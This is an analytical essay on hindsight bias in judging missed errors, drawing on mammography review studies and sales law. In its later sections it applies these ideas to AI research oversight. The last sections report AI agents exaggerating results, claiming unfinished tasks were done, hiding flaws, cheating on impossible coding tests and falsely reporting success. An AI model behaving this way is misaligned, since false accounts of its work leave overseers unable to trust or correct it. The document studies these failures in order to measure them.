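In *Influence of review design on percentages of missed interval breast cancers* (2005), six Norwegian radiologists reviewed 231 interval cancers both ways. In *Interval breast cancers in screening* (2007), Ciatto, Catarzi and colleagues had six radiologists read the same 100 mammograms, including 20 from women with interval cancers, three times, with more information each time. *Radiological review of interval cancers in Stockholm* (McCann, 1999) reports a study in which reviewers looked for 59 interval cancers among 416 other cases and also reviewed interval cases without other cases mixed in.

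| | Share called missed, blinded or mixed review | Share called missed, informed or unmixed review |
|---|---|---|
| *Influence of review design on percentages of missed interval breast cancers* | 19.9% (individuals), 23.4% (pairs) | 35.9% (individuals), 33.8% (consensus) |
| Ciatto and colleagues | 24% | 33% (partly informed), 42% (fully informed) |
| Swedish study reported by McCann | 12–15% | 25–27% |

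The share rose by 9 to 18 percentage points in the first two studies and nearly doubled in the third. Ciatto and colleagues always gave the information in the same order, so some of their increase could come from reviewers seeing the images again. The Swedish result suggests just knowing that every woman had cancer makes a large difference. Knowing this also made reviewers more suspicious in general, since one group pointed to the wrong area or the wrong breast almost as often as to the cancer.

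The definition of "missed" matters even more than the reviewers' knowledge. The Norwegian figure was 16.8% when a cancer counted as missed if at least four of the six radiologists marked it "probably benign" or worse. It dropped to 1.3%, or three cancers, when they had to mark it "probably malignant" or worse.

A later study, *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening* (Moshina, Gräwingholt and colleagues, 2024), examined the earlier images of 91 women whose next screening revealed cancer. Informed review classed 18.7% of the cancers as missed, compared with 42.9% in blinded review. But the blinded review counted a cancer as missed if two of the five radiologists marked it as even "probably benign", while the informed review required an obvious finding. The informed reviewers also discussed only cases that at least one of them had marked when blinded, so knowing the outcome could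 add little to the total.

Using the same low threshold, the blinded radiologists also marked 47.8% of the images of women whose next screening was clear, so they were no more likely to mark images from women who had cancer than from women who did not. Ciatto and colleagues' reviewers reported a "screening error" in 19% of the normal mammograms. A study that asks people to look back at missed errors therefore also needs correct items, as a test with planted errors does.

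### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after learning how something turned out, that the outcome was more predictable than it was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the classic experiments. Students read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, and estimated the chances of four possible endings. Some groups also read that one of the endings had happened, with a different ending for each group.

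Students who did not know the ending gave the British a 34% chance of victory on average. Those who read that the British had won put it at 57%. Reading that the Gurkas had won raised the estimate for a Gurka victory from 21% to 38%. Across all the events, an ending seemed 10.8 percentage points more likely to people who believed it had happened.

Fischhoff then asked students to answer as if they did not know the ending, and the effect was still 9.2 points. It was 8.7 points when others had to guess what uninformed students had answered. An expert who already knows about an error faces much the same task when judging whether a rater could have caught it.

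Attempts to replicate Fischhoff's original experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, lists one successful replication, with 890 participants, and two failed ones. But according to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), later researchers found the bias in many other settings. The comparisons of blinded and informed radiologists also don't depend on Fischhoff's experiments.

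Knowing the outcome can also change what people see. Schill, Gray and Brady (2023), in *Visual hindsight bias for abnormal mammograms in radiologists*, showed 34 radiologists abnormal mammograms with varying amounts of visual noise and asked which of two kinds of abnormality each contained. On the noisiest images, radiologists scored 0.60 if they had already seen the clear version and 0.55 if they had not, where 0.5 is guessing. The difference is small, but a reviewer can't remove this advantage by deciding to ignore the diagnosis. Similarly, all the radiologists who had overlooked the gorilla in a chest scan could see it once someone pointed it out.

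Hindsight bias may be strongest for the errors that are hardest to find. Chen, Littlefair and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of visual hindsight bias on radiologist perception*, asked 16 radiologists to sharpen blurred chest X-rays until they could see a nodule, then to blur them again until it disappeared. Once the radiologists knew where a nodule was, their threshold for seeing it changed, and it changed more for less conspicuous nodules. If this is also true of written work, experts who know the errors will underestimate the difference in difficulty between hard and easy content.

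Chen and colleagues no longer detected hindsight bias after they warned the radiologists about it and had them repeat the task. Practice could explain the improvement, because the warning always came before the second attempt. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* concludes that warnings have no discernible effect. Keeping reviewers ignorant of the outcome is safer than warning them, but some studies still tell reviewers the outcome. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, three radiologists who reviewed cases in August 2025 had the diagnostic images and the location of every cancer. The reviewers in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* looked at the screening images first to limit hindsight bias, but every case they reviewed was an interval cancer.

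### What a list of missed errors can show

Hindsight bias makes missed errors look easier to catch than they were, while the ex post label counts them all as unverifiable, even those the raters could have caught. Suppose a company has a list of 100 errors that its raters approved, and reviewers perform as they did in Ciatto and colleagues' study. Under the ex post label, all 100 are unverifiable. Fully informed reviewers would say that the raters could have caught 42, and blinded reviewers would pick out 24. Some of those 24 would be lucky guesses by reviewers who also reject correct work.

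Even a well-run blinded review makes content look harder to check than it is, because it includes only the errors that the first raters missed. Suppose some content contains 100 obvious errors, which any rater has a 90% chance of catching, and 100 subtle ones, which any rater has a 20% chance of catching. The first raters miss 10 obvious errors and 80 subtle ones. New raters who judge those 90 errors will catch 9 + 16 = 25 of them, or 28%, although they would have caught 55% of all 200.

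The list also includes only errors that were eventually discovered. Interval cancers are usually discovered because they cause symptoms, but a wrong date in an archive may never cause any trouble. If errors that are hard to check are also less likely to be discovered later, the list will contain too few of them.

Screening programmes can partly fill these gaps because they also record the cancers that radiologists caught. According to Houssami and Hunter, interval cancers make up about 17–30% of all cancers in screened women in most programmes that screen every two years. A company that kept only the errors its raters missed could not calculate an equivalent percentage. It could use the list to find errors worth studying and to see whether new raters catch some of them, but it could not compare error rates, because missed errors are only part of all errors.

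### What a reasonable examination would reveal

Sales law has long needed a standard for defects that a buyer could have found. An implied warranty is a promise of quality that the law adds to a sale even if the seller says nothing. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 2-316*, buyers who examined the goods as fully as they wished, or refused to examine them, get no such promise for "defects which an examination ought in the circumstances to have revealed". A buyer therefore has no claim over an obvious crack in a table, whether they refused to look at the table or looked and missed the crack.

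Britain's *Sale of Goods Act 1979* uses a similar test when someone buys goods based on a sample. The goods must be free of any serious defect that "would not be apparent on reasonable examination of the sample". The seller is responsible for such defects regardless of how carefully the buyer actually examined the sample.

Applied to raters, this standard distinguishes two errors in the answer about the river barrier that receive the same ex post label. A rater with a calculator should have noticed that three gates at $4 million each do not cost $14 million, but could not have learned from a two-page summary that the claim about corrosion was wrong. The standard can also be applied to correct claims, which any measure of verifiability must cover.

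If most raters don't check the sums, they will miss many errors that a reasonable examination would reveal. Training still rewards those errors, so the legal standard of reasonable examination is less useful for predicting what a model will learn than for choosing a remedy. The remedy is different instructions if raters skip the sums, and access to the report if they lack it.

People usually apply the standard after they learn of the defect, so hindsight can still affect their judgment. Schill and colleagues describe a lawsuit over a chest X-ray that a radiologist had judged normal. A second radiologist was asked whether a mass had been visible and could see one, but knew much more than the first. To avoid this, researchers could list in advance the steps they expect of a rater, such as redoing each sum and comparing each figure with the summary. Someone who doesn't know where the errors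 are could then follow the steps and record what they find.

### Research that people judge badly

Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that AI safety research done by AI agents could look convincing and still contain serious errors that nobody detects, even if the agents are not trying to sabotage it. Their argument centres on what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which are tasks "without clear evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed". One example is deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a more powerful one.

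Undetected errors follow almost directly from this definition. If people systematically approve too much of some kind of work, and the work contains errors, they will approve some of the errors. If an experiment found that reviewers caught every error in a task on the list, it would show that the task did not belong there, so it would not refute the claim that hard-to-supervise tasks produce undetected errors.

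Which tasks belong in this category is an open empirical question. Bowkis and colleagues cite examples from the history of science, including the nineteenth-century belief that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether. But people who know that the aether does not exist may find the physicists' mistake more obvious than it was at the time. A better test would measure how often reviewers misjudge a particular kind of research when neither they nor the people who chose the examples know how it turned out.

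The definition also leaves open whether training concentrates errors where reviewers miss them. Bowkis and colleagues give a separate argument for this, which is that training on human approval makes research look correct, so the errors that remain will resemble those people overlook. They present this as a difference from research by humans, which is under less pressure to win approval. The claim could be true even if training only removed errors, as in this invented example:

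| | Errors that reviewers miss 10% of the time | Errors that reviewers miss 80% of the time | Missed errors | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 50 | 45 | 45% |
| After training | 10 | 50 | 41 | 68% |

After training, five-sixths of the errors are of the kind that reviewers usually miss, up from half. The number of errors of this kind has not grown, and reviewers miss fewer errors in total. But they miss a larger share of the errors that remain, so a reviewer who relied on the earlier miss rate would still be overconfident.

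Bowkis and colleagues also give reasons unrelated to rewards for approval why errors in AI research could be hard to catch. Agents may make mistakes that people would not think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model that it is being tested. They may also produce more work than people can review carefully, or use arguments that people can't follow. So even if reviewers missed more errors in AI research than in human research, that would not show that optimisation was the cause.

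The developers' own tests that Bowkis and colleagues cite show that models sometimes misreport their work, but not that they do so more often where nobody can check. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Any report of success on an impossible task is false, so the developers could identify these errors with certainty. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

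They also propose a way to study the problem with known answers, using tasks that an expert can judge easily and a non-expert can't. The expert's verdict serves as the gold label. They suggest using these tasks to see whether new methods of supervision help non-experts, but the same tasks could test the argument about optimisation. Researchers would train one copy of a model on non-experts' approval and another on experts' approval, then have other experts find the errors in both. They might get error rates like these:

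| | Tasks that both groups can judge | Tasks that only experts can judge |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on non-experts' approval | 8% | 14% |
| Trained on experts' approval | 8% | 9% |

Both copies face the same tasks, so the difficulty of the content cannot explain why their error rates differ by 5 points in one column and are the same in the other. Equal error rates on tasks that only experts can judge would be evidence against the argument. But that result might not hold for research that even experts judge badly, and no one could repeat the experiment there.

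Another proposal is to use completed research that is too recent to be in the model's training data. The known results would provide gold labels, but the reviewers, like the model, would have to be unaware of them. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having one team prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team looks for them. This would show which errors are easiest to hide, but not whether ordinary training produces them.

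### Overselling on tasks that are hard to check

Ryan Greenblatt's April 2026 essay for Redwood Research starts from experience rather than a definition. Greenblatt found that AI agents often exaggerated what they had achieved, stopped early while claiming to have finished, or failed to mention problems. This happened mostly on tasks that were large or difficult, outside ordinary software engineering, or hard to check with a program.

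Greenblatt expects such behaviour to last longest on tasks that are very hard to check, and gives several signs of them:

- Human experts often disagree about the answer.
- A program can't usefully check the work.
- Checking the work may not be much easier than doing it.
- The work may be conceptually confusing.

None of these signs refers to errors that a reviewer missed, so the claim is not circular. Researchers could measure the first three before seeing any of an agent's work, by recording how often experts disagree, whether an automatic test exists, and how long people take to check a task compared with doing it. The last sign is less useful, because confusing work is probably also more difficult for the agent.

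Greenblatt could report only the overselling that someone noticed. This makes the pattern more striking, since people should notice less overselling where checking is hard. If Greenblatt noticed 80% of cases on easily checked tasks and 40% on the others, eight observed cases of each kind would mean ten actual cases on the easily checked tasks and twenty on the others.

But the essay gives no such counts, and Greenblatt acknowledges the limits of the evidence. It comes mainly from personal use of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, with some impressions from other people. Greenblatt often gave the models unusual, very difficult tasks and let them run for a long time without supervision, which probably made the problems more common and more visible. It was often unclear whether an agent was misrepresenting its work or wasn't capable enough to do it properly.

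Some of the examples were also easy to check once Greenblatt thought to. One agent built a set of questions meant to require several steps of reasoning, but the questions gave away an intermediate answer. The agent presented a sample without mentioning the flaw, then identified it immediately when Greenblatt asked whether there were any issues. Another agent reported that it had set up some new computers, although the set-up script had printed errors showing that it had failed. A reasonable examination would have revealed both problems, so they are not evidence of overselling in content that nobody could check.

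Greenblatt also made predictions that could turn out to be wrong. For tasks like those in the essay, Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that the problems would be greatly reduced within a year and about a 45% chance that they would almost disappear. Greenblatt thought similar problems would very likely persist on tasks that are very hard to check. To test this, researchers would need to classify tasks by the first three signs before giving them to agents, and include both difficult tasks that are easy to check and simple tasks that are hard to check.

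They would also need gold labels, which are hard to get for tasks on which experts disagree. Overselling is easier to label, because it is often a false statement about what the agent did. If an agent reports that it ran all twelve experiments and the log contains nine, the report is wrong whatever experts think of the conclusions. Researchers could compare every such statement with the logs and calculate the share that are false for each kind of task. If agents made false statements equally often on easy-to-check and hard-to-check tasks of similar difficulty, Greenblatt's impression would probably reflect difficulty or unusual use.

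Greenblatt suspects that the cause is how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during training. Testing this would require versions of the model from before and after the training, which usually only the developer has. Logs also aren't enough to identify every kind of overselling, because a reader can use them to check whether an agent ran an experiment, but not whether it was right to call the result important.
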